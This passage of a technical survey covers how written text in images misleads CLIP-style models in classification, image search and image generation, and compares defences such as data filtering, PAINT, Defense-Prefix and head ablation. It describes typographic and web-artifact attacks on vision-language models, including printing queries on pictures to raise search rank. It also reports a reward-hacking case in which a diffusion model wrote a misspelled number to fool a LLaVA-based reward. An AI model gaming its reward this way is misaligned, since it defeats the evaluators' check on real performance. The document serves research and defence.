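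CLIP-style training doesn't always increase such dependence. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays with watermarks that revealed the diagnosis. When the watermarks later indicated the wrong diagnosis, an ordinary network's area under the ROC curve fell to 0.012, which means its predictions followed the watermark almost every time. A network of the same design that was first trained on images and text also got worse, but its predictions often contradicted the watermark.

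These results may differ because some of the marks are words that the model can use and others are not. *SwordBench* (2026), which prints category names such as "church" on ImageNet pictures, gives a similar explanation for why DINOv2 differs from CLIP and SigLIP in its tests. DINOv2 learns from pictures alone, so its training does not teach it to use writing as a hint about the label.

### Searching the web for accidental cues

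Carton watermarks and truck logos were found one at a time. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, automated the search for logos and text that change a model's prediction. They extracted 87,000 of these items from the web pictures in CC12M, excluding any text that exactly matched a label. To test an item against a target label, they pasted it onto a few pictures from other categories and counted how often the prediction changed to that label. The tasks included estimating a person's age, naming the country in a photograph and identifying aircraft.

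Many of the items that changed predictions have an understandable connection to the label. "Retirement" and the misspelling "senors" moved predictions towards "senior", as did medical symbols without any text. Red and white designs resembling the Japanese flag moved predictions towards "Japan". Text had the largest effect, followed by logos with text and then logos without text.

The researchers counted a changed prediction only if the model still gave the right answer when a blank patch covered the same area, so covering part of the picture can't explain the results. But they selected the most effective items out of 87,000 and then searched for the best place to put them. The results therefore show that ordinary web graphics can act as cues, but they don't show that the average logo on a shirt changes a prediction.

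### How much of a benchmark score comes from reading

A direct test would be to paint out all the text in a benchmark's images, paint over equally large areas without text as a control, and compare zero-shot accuracy for each category. There seems to be no published test of this kind for ImageNet, packaged products or logos, and the available estimates are indirect.

The closest test of whether text helps ordinary classification comes from Hufe and colleagues, who blurred detected words in clean ImageNet-100 pictures and found that accuracy barely changed. Liu and colleagues suppressed attention heads that carry text. With one method of choosing the heads, accuracy on the same clean pictures was unchanged in ViT-L/14 and fell by 0.4 points in ViT-H/14 and 0.5 in ViT-g/14. In the truck experiment, removing the text features did not lower accuracy on the original pictures, even though the eight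 categories include police vans and fire engines, which often have their names on the side.

Reading thus seems to add very little to average accuracy on ImageNet, though it could still have large effects in a few categories. If "web site" and "book jacket" each lost 50 points without text, the average over 1,000 categories would fall by only 0.1 points.

Other tasks probably depend on text more. Removing text heads from ViT-L reduced performance more on aircraft models and dishes than on ImageNet-100, though some of that loss may have other causes than reading. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (2026) compares zero-shot models on matching pictures of packaged goods to a catalogue. How a model's training data was filtered predicted its results better than its size did. Some filters keep more captions that repeat printed text than others do,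 so reading could be part of the reason, but the comparison doesn't separate it from other effects of filtering.

### What the labelled apple shows

People disagree about whether CLIP makes a mistake when it labels the apple with the note as an iPod. Some say the model is wrong because the picture shows an apple. Others blame the label list, which has no entry for an apple with a note on it.

In the Alignment Newsletter in 2021, Rohin Shah blamed the list of labels for the error. He said that CLIP might register both the apple and the note but has to choose a single ImageNet category, and he cautioned against saying that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. Gwern Branwen replied that these were attacks "only in the most generous interpretation possible" and pointed to a Twitter thread and a video that demonstrate the effect of better-worded labels. They show that rewording can work, but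 Shah's summary of them gives no success rates.

Simple arithmetic shows why it can. In the worked example, the picture with the note has a similarity of 0.24 with "apple" and 0.27 with "iPod". Suppose we add the label "an apple with a note saying iPod", and that its embedding is the sum of the other two labels' embeddings, scaled back to length 1. If those two have a cosine similarity of $c$ with each other, the new label's similarity with the picture is

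$$s = \frac{0.24 + 0.27}{\sqrt{2 + 2c}}$$

With $c = 0.7$, $s$ is 0.277, and the new label gets about 65% of the probability. With $c = 0.8$, $s$ is 0.269, and "iPod" still scores slightly higher. A real text encoder doesn't simply add embeddings, but the example shows that a label that names both things can, but doesn't always, score higher than the labels that name only one.

CLIP can give a strange answer when the right label is missing. In an example from Noever and Noever, it classified a handwritten cardboard sign with the word "hunger" as a doormat. ImageNet has no category for such a sign, and a doormat is at least a flat object that often has words on it.

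The label list can't fully explain this, though, because the attacks by Goh and colleagues also worked on linear probes, which don't use label texts. In the experiments with colored words, rewording the labels did not remove CLIP's preference for the written word.

Qraitem and colleagues later ran a more controlled test of prompts. They used text and logo detectors to find the items added to each picture, then described those items in the prompt, as in "a photo of a dog with cat written on it". This reduced the rate at which the items misled the model by up to 15%, and text remained the most effective kind of item. Their texts never matched a label exactly, so the result may not apply to the word "iPod" on an apple. It is still the best measurement available, and the benefit was much smaller than the 2021 demonstrations suggested.

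Shah is therefore probably right about the embedding, which can contain both the apple and the note. But someone sorting fruit needs the answer "apple", so for that purpose the classifier has failed. Adding the right label also requires knowing what the note says, which means running a text detector on new pictures first.

### Writing the candidate labels into the picture

If the right word helps so much, a system could try adding it on purpose. The difficulty is that it would have to know the right label first. Shi and Yang (2023), in *LoGoPrompt*, get around this by trying several labels:

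1. Classify the plain picture and keep the five most probable labels.
2. For each of the five, make a copy of the picture with a small block pasted in that shows the label's name.
3. Record the probability of each label in the plain picture and in its own copy, and choose the label with the highest value.

With an unmodified CLIP, this would work badly, because pasting "cat" onto a photograph of a dog can make "cat" win. Shi and Yang therefore train the system on a few labelled pictures per category. The encoders stay fixed, and training adjusts only the text prompts, by minimising

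$$L = -\log \frac{\min\left(p(y \mid x),\; p(y \mid x_y)\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(p(c_k \mid x),\; p(c_k \mid x_{c_k})\right)}$$

$y$ is the right label, the $c_k$ are wrong labels, and $x_c$ is the picture $x$ with the name of $c$ pasted in. The loss is small only if the right label scores well whether or not its name is in the picture and the wrong labels score badly even when their names are in it. The system therefore learns to give a word less weight when the rest of the picture contradicts it.

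The table shows average accuracy over 11 datasets with ViT-B/16. Training used 16 pictures per category from half of the categories, and the last column shows accuracy on the other half. CoOp and CoCoOp are earlier methods that also learn text prompts but do not change the pictures.

| Method | Categories used in training | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% |
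| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% |
| LoGoPrompt | 84.5% | 74.2% |

On new categories, LoGoPrompt avoids the losses of the earlier methods but does no better than plain CLIP on average. It gains 2.7 points on ImageNet and loses 1.6 on aircraft.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the words. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 encoder, CoOp scored 62.95%. Adding pictures of the category names as extra training examples gave 63.12%, and pasting the names into the training pictures and using an ordinary loss gave 63.54%. The full method reached 66.34%, so most of the gain depends on the selection procedure and its loss. Changing the size of the block made little difference. These comparisons don't include blocks without lettering.

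CLIP also matches photographs to pictures of their category names much less accurately than to text prompts. Materzyńska and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by comparing them with pictures of the 1,000 category names instead of with text embeddings. Accuracy was 10.6%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but well below the 63.4% the same model reached with text prompts.

### Building a zero-shot classifier

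The choice of labels depends on whether the writing in an image should affect its classification. For packaged goods, the labels should include the brand and variety as they appear on the package, since CLIP can match those words directly. If the task is to recognise objects whatever is written on them, the list should at least include labels for the signs, posters and packages that appear in the pictures. Otherwise CLIP has to assign them to some other object, as it did with the doormat. Labels such as "an apple with a note on it" are easy to add, and the system can count them as "apple" afterwards. Judging by the evidence, such labels will probably prevent some errors but not most.

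The developer should then report accuracy separately for pictures with and without text, because an overall score can hide a failure like the one with the X-rays. Sorting the pictures takes little work. *Scoring, Not Learning* sorted 165,769 pictures into wrapped and unwrapped cheese using 208 hand-labelled pictures and a simple classifier on CLIP features. Each group needs enough pictures to give a reliable error rate, though. With 25 pictures, an error rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way.

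Blurring or painting out the text and classifying the pictures again shows which predictions depend on it. Maini and colleagues found that a text detector generally draws tight boxes around text and that masking those boxes seldom damages the useful parts of a picture. Painting over other areas of the same size is the control. If accuracy falls on packages, the classifier is using their text as intended, but if predictions change for bags and shirts, it is probably using words it should ignore.

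Testing for accidental cues requires adding them to images, because the benchmark may contain the same cues as the training data. Kauffmann and colleagues' method is easy to copy. It involves putting a watermark or logo that is common in the collection on every test picture and checking which labels gain. A label that gains from an unrelated mark needs a closer look, even if its accuracy on the original pictures is high.

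## Text in image search, CLIP scores and image generation

An image search engine compares the user's query with many pictures, whereas a classifier compares one picture with many labels. Queries are not limited to a list fixed in advance, so any words visible in a picture may match something a user types. A picture that shows the query's words can then rank above pictures of what the query describes.

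### Three pictures for one query

Suppose someone searches a collection for "red bicycle". It contains a plain photograph of a red bicycle, a poster that has the words "red bicycle" but no bicycle, and a copy of the photograph with "Summer sale" printed across it. For illustration, let CLIP give them these similarities:

| Rank | Picture | Similarity with "red bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poster with the words | 0.31 |
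| 2 | Plain photograph | 0.28 |
| 3 | Photograph with "Summer sale" | 0.258 |

The poster's score is realistic, since OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gave pictures of typed words an average similarity of 0.317 with the same words entered as text. The third score comes from the simplified model used for the apple. In that model, "summer sale" adds nothing to the match with "red bicycle", and rescaling the embedding divides the score of 0.28 by 1.085, which gives 0.258.

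This division doesn't change which label scores highest in classification, but in a search it lowers only the score of the picture with the writing. A photograph of a blue bicycle with a similarity of 0.27 would now rank above a photograph of a red one. Unrelated text that is harmless in classification can therefore lower a picture's rank in a search. Lin and colleagues give real examples of such distracting text, including watermarks and the name "EMILY" on a bag.

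Text can also affect many results at once. If ten posters with the words "red bicycle" score higher than every photograph, they fill the first ten places, even if the collection has many good photographs.

Whether the poster is a wrong result depends on the user. Someone trying to find a poster they once saw would want it first and someone shopping for a bicycle would not, but CLIP receives the same two words from both.

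### What training on text does to search

Lin and colleagues compared BLIP models trained on different selections of 3 million LAION image-caption pairs to measure how training on pictures with text changes retrieval. The table shows text-to-image recall at 1, the percentage of captions for which the model ranked the right photograph first. TextCaps is the test that often requires reading text in the picture.

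| Training pairs | TextCaps | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Only pictures with text | 70.1 | 42.9 |
| Random | 56.3 | 48.9 |
| Only pictures without text | 31.8 | 50.0 |
| Text, every caption word repeated | 61.8 | 33.6 |

Compared with training on random pairs, training only on pictures without text raised the score on COCO by one point but lowered it on TextCaps by more than 24, a bad tradeoff for a search engine that has to handle both kinds of query. Training only on pictures with text raised the TextCaps score by 14 points and lowered the COCO score by six.

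However, more repetition does not always help with reading tasks. Models trained on captions that only repeat printed words did worse on both tests than models trained on all kinds of pictures with text. TextCaps captions also describe the scene around the text, so a model needs to recognize objects as well as words.

Lin and colleagues chose BLIP, which is not a plain CLIP model, because it could do retrieval, captioning and question answering. It was fine-tuned for retrieval, so these results aren't zero-shot.

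Lin and colleagues also tested plain CLIP models on retrieval. With a ResNet-50 encoder and 12 million training pairs, the average score on DataComp's retrieval tests was 35.4% for random pairs, 36.1% for pairs without text in the image and 19.2% for pairs with text only. Leaving out pairs with text raised the retrieval score by less than a point, but raised ImageNet accuracy by almost five. They report no TextCaps results for these models, so the size of the loss on reading tasks is known only for BLIP.

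### Searching for the written word

In scene-text retrieval, the user wants every picture in which a given word is visible. Shops can use it to find products by the words on their packages, and archives can use it to find books by their covers. A picture that shows the object but not the word is a wrong result. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Focus, Distinguish, and Prompt* that CLIP can return a picture of a house for the query "house" when the user wants the written word.

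The usual measure is mean average precision (mAP). For a query with $R$ correct pictures, the average precision is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{picture } k \text{ is correct}} \frac{\text{correct pictures among the first } k}{k}$$

If the two correct pictures for a query are ranked 1st and 4th, the average precision is $(1/1 + 2/4)/2$, or 75%. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all queries.

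Zeng and colleagues tested OpenAI's ResNet models without further training and then built a system, FDP, on top of them. The table compares both with the best earlier system designed for the task. IIIT-STR has 10,000 pictures from web search, SVT has 249 street scenes and TotalText has 300 test pictures. The last column gives pictures processed per second.

| System | IIIT-STR | SVT | TotalText | Speed |
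|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50, unchanged | 52.9 | 65.1 | 38.5 | 76 |
| CLIP RN50x16, unchanged | 53.0 | 76.6 | 43.5 | 29 |
| Best earlier dedicated system | 77.4 | 91.0 | 80.1 | 11 |
| FDP, small | 81.8 | 82.6 | 65.3 | 45 |
| FDP, large | 89.5 | 89.6 | 79.2 | 12 |

Unchanged CLIP beats two of the older dedicated systems on IIIT-STR but falls far short of the best one. Zeng and colleagues give two main reasons for the gap. Text often takes up a small part of the picture, so CLIP misses it at its normal input size. CLIP also links words to things, which helps with content words such as "coffee" and "hotel" but not with function words such as "and" and "with". On SVT, all three unchanged CLIP models they tested did clearly worse on function words. CLIP also has trouble separating words with similar spellings and meanings, such as "advice" and "advise".

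FDP deals with these problems as follows:

1. It pads each picture to a square and enlarges the input, from 224 to 640 pixels in the small version and from 384 to 960 in the large one.
2. A small added network estimates where the text is, and CLIP's final attention layer gives those places more weight.
3. The system combines the result with CLIP's embedding of the phrase "scene text", to bring out information about writing.
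4. It sorts the query into content words or function words and puts a learned prompt for that group in front of it.
5. It ranks the pictures by cosine similarity with the query.

The first three steps don't depend on the query, so a search engine can process each picture once and reuse the result. Training uses about 5,000 photographs with English text. For each word, it also includes the five dictionary words with the closest spellings, to penalise confusions that CLIP's original training rarely penalised.

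Most of the improvement came from enlarging the input and training new position information to fit it. These changes alone raised the small version from 52.9 to 75.7 on IIIT-STR, and everything else added another six points. Zeng and colleagues conclude that input size is critical. The training itself probably contributed too, because the unchanged RN50x16 takes 384-pixel pictures and does no better on this test than RN50 at 224. Many IIIT-STR pictures contain no text, so part of the task is to stop ranking pictures of houses above pictures containing the word "house", and a larger input alone wouldn't correct that.

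The large version of FDP is still slightly behind the best earlier system on SVT and TotalText, where the words are often small and include more function words. Dividing each image into four parts and combining the results puts FDP ahead on all three tests, but slows it to three images per second.

CLIP's text encoder can embed a whole phrase at once, which helps when searching for phrases. Zeng and colleagues collected 1,080 pictures for 36 phrases such as "school bus". The small version of FDP scored 92.3 on them, against 89.4 for an earlier system that searched for each word separately and averaged the scores. For "no smoking", the earlier system also returned pictures containing the words "no engine" and "no softener". In a few examples, FDP could also find text by its color, font or position, which a search through transcribed words cannot do unless the transcription records these details.

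Newer systems still avoid a separate OCR step. *CLIP is Almost All You Need* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps CLIP as the basis and trains only small additions. One addition gives the image encoder more information about position, which could plausibly help it distinguish words that differ only in letter order, such as "Paris" and "Pairs". *MSTAR* (2025) handles several types of query without needing boxes drawn around the text. *Beyond Cropped Regions* (2025) extends the task to Chinese text in varied layouts and gives CLIP the whole image instead of cropped text.

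Users often want to search for both words and a scene, such as a café with a particular name. *Heterogeneous Prompt-Guided Entity Inferring and Distilling for Scene-Text Aware Cross-Modal Retrieval*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues, addresses this task, in which the text in a picture supplements what the picture shows.

For full pages, extracting the text first still seems better than searching page images. *Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval* (2026) compares the two approaches on passages from 130 scientific documents. Each passage was searched both as text and as a rendered page image, with a 100-token excerpt as the query. As the passages grew longer, page-image search got worse faster than text search. Text search also worked for queries about figures, because captions and nearby paragraphs usually describe them. These results concern dense pages, so they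 don't contradict the good results for single words and short phrases on signs.

### Search results that text can mislead

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how much a readable word in a picture raises its rank in image search. The closest work concerns patterns that an attacker computes. *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025) studies how to raise a video's rank for chosen text queries. It also describes an earlier attack on image search that adds patches resembling QR codes to pictures. Sellers and advertisers would have an obvious motive to raise their products' rank, and printing a popular query on a product picture would require no computation.

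A word printed on a picture could change the picture's rank a lot even if it changes its similarity with the query only slightly. Suppose a collection has 100,000 pictures whose similarities with a query follow a bell curve, with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.025. A picture with a similarity of 0.20 would rank about 21,000th. If printing the query on it added 0.06 to its similarity, it would rise to about 70th, and if printing it added 0.08, it would be in the top five.

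Getting a picture to the top of search results is also harder than changing its classification. On SCAM, the attack word only has to score higher than one object label, but to reach the top of a search, a picture has to score higher than every real match in the collection. Success would therefore depend on the query. A large collection has thousands of good photographs for "dog", but a picture with a rare product's name written on it might have no competition when someone searches for that product.

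One could measure this by printing each COCO caption's main noun on random photographs and recording how many places the photographs rise in the search results for that caption. Printing unrelated words of the same length on other copies would show how much of the change comes from the word's meaning, and how far ordinary watermarks and slogans lower a picture's rank.

A search engine could separate matches on what a picture shows from matches on its text by storing two embeddings for each picture that contains text, one of the original and one with the text painted out. If only the original scores well, the match probably comes from the text. The engine could then let users choose between pictures of a red bicycle and pictures whose text mentions one. This would require running a text detector over the whole collection and would double the embedding storage for pictures that contain text.

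### CLIP as a judge of generated pictures

Words written in a generated picture can raise its CLIP score, which is used to measure how well the picture fits its prompt. The same thing happens when CLIP is used to filter training data. Suppose an image generator makes two pictures for the prompt "a red bicycle". One shows a well-drawn bicycle and scores 0.29. The other shows a bicycle with three wheels and would score 0.27, but the word "bicycle" on its frame raises its score to 0.30, above that of the better picture.

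Choosing the best of many pictures makes this more common. If 5% of a generator's pictures contain words from the prompt, and such pictures always score highest, then the winner among 20 pictures contains the words with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

A fault that affects one picture in twenty would appear in almost two thirds of the selected ones. In practice, a picture with the words in it won't always be selected, so this is an upper limit under these assumptions.

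Some prompts specify text that should appear in the image, such as "a shop sign that says OPEN". CLIP's ability to read is useful for scoring these images, because the text is the most important part of the request. But CLIP is poor at checking spelling, so it is safer to check the text with an OCR program and use the CLIP score for the rest of the picture.

### Pictures that spell out their prompt

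CLIP can also guide a generator while it makes a picture. In VQGAN+CLIP, an image network called VQGAN turns a grid of codes into a picture. The procedure starts from some set of codes, uses CLIP to compute the picture's similarity with the prompt, adjusts the codes to raise that similarity, and repeats this many times. The similarity doesn't have to come from a drawn object, so if letters raise it, the adjustments will produce letters.

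Image generators guided by CLIP sometimes write the prompt in the picture. In pictures that Azuma and Matsui made this way, the words "peas", "corn" and "flower" appeared next to the things they name. Materzyńska and colleagues saw the same with "peas", "time", "focus" and "police". Some of these words would be natural in a real photograph, since police cars usually have "police" on them, but this explains the flower example less well because flowers seldom carry a label.

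Materzyńska and colleagues also found that nonsense prompts were more likely to produce text. They suggest that a nonsense string has no visual meaning, so a picture could match mainly its letters.

Materzyńska and colleagues then trained one projection of CLIP's embeddings to remove information about spelling and another to keep it. Pictures generated with the first projection still showed what the words mean but no longer spelled them. Those generated with the second contained imperfect but legible letters. Azuma and Matsui instead put their Defense-Prefix token before the word in the prompt. Their pictures still showed the object, but the lettering became nonsense strings.

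The image network was the same each time, so these changes are good evidence that the correct spelling came from CLIP's score. Text-like shapes can remain after the link to the prompt's spelling is gone, as the nonsense strings show. For nonsense prompts, the projection that removes spelling also still produced a text-like texture, though it looked less like the Latin alphabet. Most of the evidence is selected examples, so we can't use it to estimate how often an average prompt leads to writing.

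### A generator that wrote the number

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, came across a similar problem with a different judge. They started with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise from it in many small steps. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that its finished pictures earn a higher reward. In the simplest version of their method, the direction of the adjustment is

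$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ is the picture with $t$ noise-removal steps left, $x_0$ is the finished picture, $r$ is the reward and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Training makes the steps that led to high-reward pictures more probable, regardless of why the reward was high.

To judge whether a picture fitted its prompt, Black and colleagues asked LLaVA, the vision-language model, to describe it. They then compared the description with the prompt using BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts. They used its recall version, which looks for the best match in the description for each word of the prompt:

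$$R = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\, \max_{d \in D}\; p \cdot d$$

$P$ and $D$ are the sets of word vectors for the prompt and the description. For the prompt "six turtles", a description gets a high reward if it mentions six turtles, even if it also mentions other things.

When prompts specified a number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number instead of drawing that many. One picture has the letters "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Writing was apparently an easier way to make LLaVA's description match the prompt than drawing exactly six turtles. The misspelling suggests that the text only had to be close enough to influence that description.

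The reward compared two texts, so this is not a failure of the CLIP score. LLaVA receives its pictures through a CLIP encoder, but the experiment doesn't show whether the encoder or the language model caused the error.

The same work includes a reward that does depend directly on CLIP embeddings. A linear model, trained on 176,000 human ratings, uses them to predict how attractive people will find a picture. Optimizing this reward turned realistic pictures into artistic drawings, and Black and colleagues report no pictures with the prompt written in them. That makes sense, because the model never compares the picture with the prompt, so writing the prompt's words in the picture would not raise the reward by matching the prompt.

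This kind of failure is generally called *reward hacking*, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a gain on an imperfect substitute for the true goal that worsens performance on the goal itself. Current training uses many such substitutes, including predictors of human preference, object detectors and vision-language models fine-tuned to check pictures against prompts. An object detector looks for the requested objects, so a number written in the picture should do less to raise its score, though detectors built on CLIP can also mistake a written word for an object.

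*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models still encourage unrequested, garbled text. The remedy is a separate reward that penalises such text. This check needs only one picture, whereas detecting a gradual drift in style requires comparing the new model's picture with one from the original model. The check targets malformed text, so a generator might still score higher by writing the prompt's words correctly in the picture.

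## Defences and what they cost

Defences meant to keep words in an image from misleading CLIP can change the training data, the trained network, the label texts or the images themselves. They differ in how much data and computation they need, and in how much of CLIP's ability to read they remove.

### Training on pictures without text

A model cannot learn to read text in images if it never sees any during training. Cao and colleagues compared four versions of their training data: all 1.1 billion pairs, a random sample, only the pairs without text in the picture, and all the pairs with any text in the picture blurred. They trained a ViT-B/16 on each version for 340,000 steps on 256 TPU chips.

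They also built a test called ImageNet-Atr by printing the name of a wrong category at a random place on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. To choose the words, they ran OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on 1% of the pictures and noted which categories it confused. If the sample showed no confusion for a category, they used the category with the most similar text embedding. The sample had only 500 pictures for 1,000 categories, and the model gets about 68% of ImageNet right, so the sample can have revealed only about 160 mistakes. Most of the words must therefore have come from the text embeddings. Words from both sources tend to name things that CLIP represents as similar to the object, so they should mislead it more often than random words would.

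| Model | Training pairs | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-Atr |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 68.4% | 31.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | all 1.1 billion | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | pictures with text left out | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | all 1.1 billion | 76.0% | 41.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | pictures with text left out | 76.3% | 74.6% |

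The printed words lowered the ordinary ViT-B/16 model's score by 33 points, but lowered the score of the one trained without text by only two. Blurring was much less effective, probably because detectors miss some words. If a detector finds nine of the ten words on a poster, filtering removes the whole poster, but blurring leaves one legible word that may still match the caption.

Leaving out text also improved clean accuracy, by 2.1 points with ViT-B/16 but only 0.3 with ViT-L/14. Cao and colleagues expect their models to overlook useful text, such as the title on a book cover, and recommend a separate OCR program for reading it. They did not measure how much reading ability the models lost.

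Lin and colleagues measured the effect of removing pictures that contain text by training BLIP on 3 million LAION pairs with and without them. Without these pictures, retrieval on TextCaps fell sharply, and the score for writing TextCaps captions fell from 53.7 to 41.5. Accuracy on two sets of questions about text in photographs fell from 15.4% to 13.7% and from 10.5% to 9.3%. The model did slightly better on ordinary questions and captions.

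### A text-free version of LAION

Lin and colleagues also released a filtered version of LAION-2B and a CLIP model trained on it. They removed every image with detected text, kept only image-caption pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and a high score for visual appeal, and removed duplicates. This left 107 million pairs.

In the typed-word test, the new model gave an average similarity of 0.163, about half the 0.317 of OpenAI's model. It also scored lower than OpenAI's model on ImageNet (52.6% accuracy, against 63.3%) and on average over 38 tasks (44.3%, against 52.5%). OpenAI's model had almost four times as many training pairs, so the defence may not account for all of the drop in these scores.

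The smaller dataset is a more likely cause of the lower scores than the lack of text in the images, although Lin and colleagues' other filters may also have had an effect. With 12 million LAION pairs in each dataset and a ResNet-50 encoder, training on images without text raised the 38-task average from 35.4% to 37.2%. Cao and colleagues' text-free model, trained on 0.7 billion pairs, also beat OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet.

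Removing every picture with text also discards useful pairs. In Maini and colleagues' hand-sorted sample of LAION, only the text in the picture matched the caption in about a fifth of the pairs, but another 29% had text and also showed something the caption described. Their filter, T-MARS, keeps many of these. It masks the text in each picture, recomputes the CLIP score and drops the pairs that now match badly.

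*Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training* (2023) describes another selective method, DiHT. According to Lin and colleagues, DiHT removes image-caption pairs when the OCR program gives the text a high confidence score and enough of that text matches the caption.

All of these filters require training a model from scratch, so they are of little use to someone who has already deployed one.

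### Changing a trained model

PAINT, the method introduced in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, starts from an existing CLIP model. It fine-tunes a copy on pictures with misleading words and then mixes the old and new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{patch}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.35$, a weight that fine-tuning raised from 0.20 to 0.40 becomes 0.27. Moving the weights only part of the way to their fine-tuned values is meant to protect the model's other abilities, which fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage.

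Azuma and Matsui applied PAINT with this value to OpenAI's ViT-B/32, using ImageNet-100 pictures with wrong category names printed on them. They tested the resulting model on ten classification datasets, both clean and with printed words, and on the three smaller collections of handwritten notes. Average accuracy rose from 34.6% to 49.9% with printed words and from 46.8% to 55.0% with handwritten notes. Accuracy on clean images fell from 61.6% to 59.6%.

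PAINT gained about twice as much on print as on handwriting. The same procedure printed the words for both training and testing, using three fonts, eight colors and similar sizes, so PAINT may have learned partly to ignore words that look like those. But Defense-Prefix, which used the same kind of training pictures, gained more on handwriting (17.7 points) than on print (9.6 points).

Materzyńska and colleagues leave both encoders as they are and multiply their outputs by a learned matrix $W$. The similarity between a picture $x$ and a label $t$ becomes

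$$s = \frac{(Wx)\cdot(Wt)}{\lVert Wx\rVert\,\lVert Wt\rVert}$$

In the simplified model of the apple, a note adds a vector $v$ to the picture's embedding. Since $W(x+v) = Wx + Wv$, the note has no effect if the matrix $W$ maps $v$ to zero. But $W$ also removes anything else that CLIP represents in the same direction, from every picture. Training $W$ used ImageNet pictures and about 182,000 English words.

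This projection lowered average clean accuracy on the ten datasets from 61.6% to 49.5%, the largest drop among the methods that Azuma and Matsui compared. On car models, clean accuracy fell from 58.7% to 40.3%. With misleading words printed on the cars, accuracy was 15.8% with the projection, lower than the 21.0% for CLIP without any defence.

### A learned prefix for the labels

Defense-Prefix changes only the label texts. Azuma and Matsui put a new token, [DP], before the object's name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". They train one vector for this token and leave both encoders unchanged. Each training example is an ImageNet-100 picture and a copy with a wrong category name printed on it.

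The defence loss is the ordinary classification loss on the copy, computed with the prefixed labels. If $y$ is the right label and $\bar{x}$ is the embedding of the copy, then

$$L_0 = -\log p(y \mid \bar{x},\ \text{labels with prefix})$$

This loss is small when CLIP still recognizes the dog although the picture has "bird" written on it. Minimizing it alone could change what the labels mean, so an identity loss compares the results for the clean picture with and without the prefix:

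$$L_1 = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

$p_k$ is the probability of label $k$ without the prefix, and $q_k$ is its probability with the prefix. The identity loss is zero if the prefix doesn't change these probabilities. If "dog" and "mouse" have probabilities of 90% and 10% without the prefix but 60% and 40% with it, the loss is about 0.23. Training minimizes $L_0 + 3L_1$.

Both losses are necessary. Removing the identity loss lowered average clean accuracy from 60.9% to 55.4%, and removing the defence loss lowered accuracy on the handwritten notes from 64.5% to 51.2%. Moving the token to the end of the sentence lowered accuracy on the notes to 55.7%, and using three tokens instead of one lowered clean accuracy to 47.3%.

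Changing the labels can help even though the misleading word still affects the picture's embedding. The defence works if a photograph of a mouse and the written word "mouse" affect the embedding differently, as the experiments by Lemesle and colleagues suggest. The prefix, which is in effect a rewording of the label found by training, can then move the label towards photographs of mice and away from pictures of the word.

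An image search service can add the prefix and keep the embeddings of its stored pictures, whereas PAINT and the projection would require recomputing them. The prefix also works in other systems that use CLIP's text encoder. Azuma and Matsui added it to RegionCLIP, which finds and names objects in a picture, and tested it on COCO pictures with a misleading word on each object. When they gave the system the correct outlines, its score rose from 25.0 to 41.0, compared with about 65 on clean pictures. When RegionCLIP had to find the objects itself, the score rose only from 11.0 to 14.4.

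Clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on average, but it fell from 44.6% to 40.6% on textures and from 66.3% to 63.8% on flowers. When Hufe and colleagues trained the prefix for a larger model, accuracy on aircraft fell by 3.4 points.

### The defences on the same photographs

Two groups tested several defences on the same collections of photographs with handwritten notes. The table gives accuracy for base-sized models. It includes head ablation, which switches off the attention heads that carry text. Liu and colleagues ran all the tests on the LAION model.

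| Model | Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | none | 47.2 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | PAINT | 53.6 | 53.2 | 58.2 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | spelling projection | 57.6 | 77.8 | 55.5 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | Defense-Prefix | 58.0 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| LAION ViT-B/16 | none | 56.3 | 52.2 | 60.2 |
| LAION ViT-B/16 | Defense-Prefix | 65.6 | 84.4 | 68.0 |
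| LAION ViT-B/16 | head ablation, Dyslexify | 67.9 | 83.9 | 69.9 |
| LAION ViT-B/16 | head ablation, random directions | 68.7 | 88.3 | 73.8 |

Only rows for the same model are comparable, because the encoders differ and the two groups seem to have used slightly different copies of the smaller datasets.

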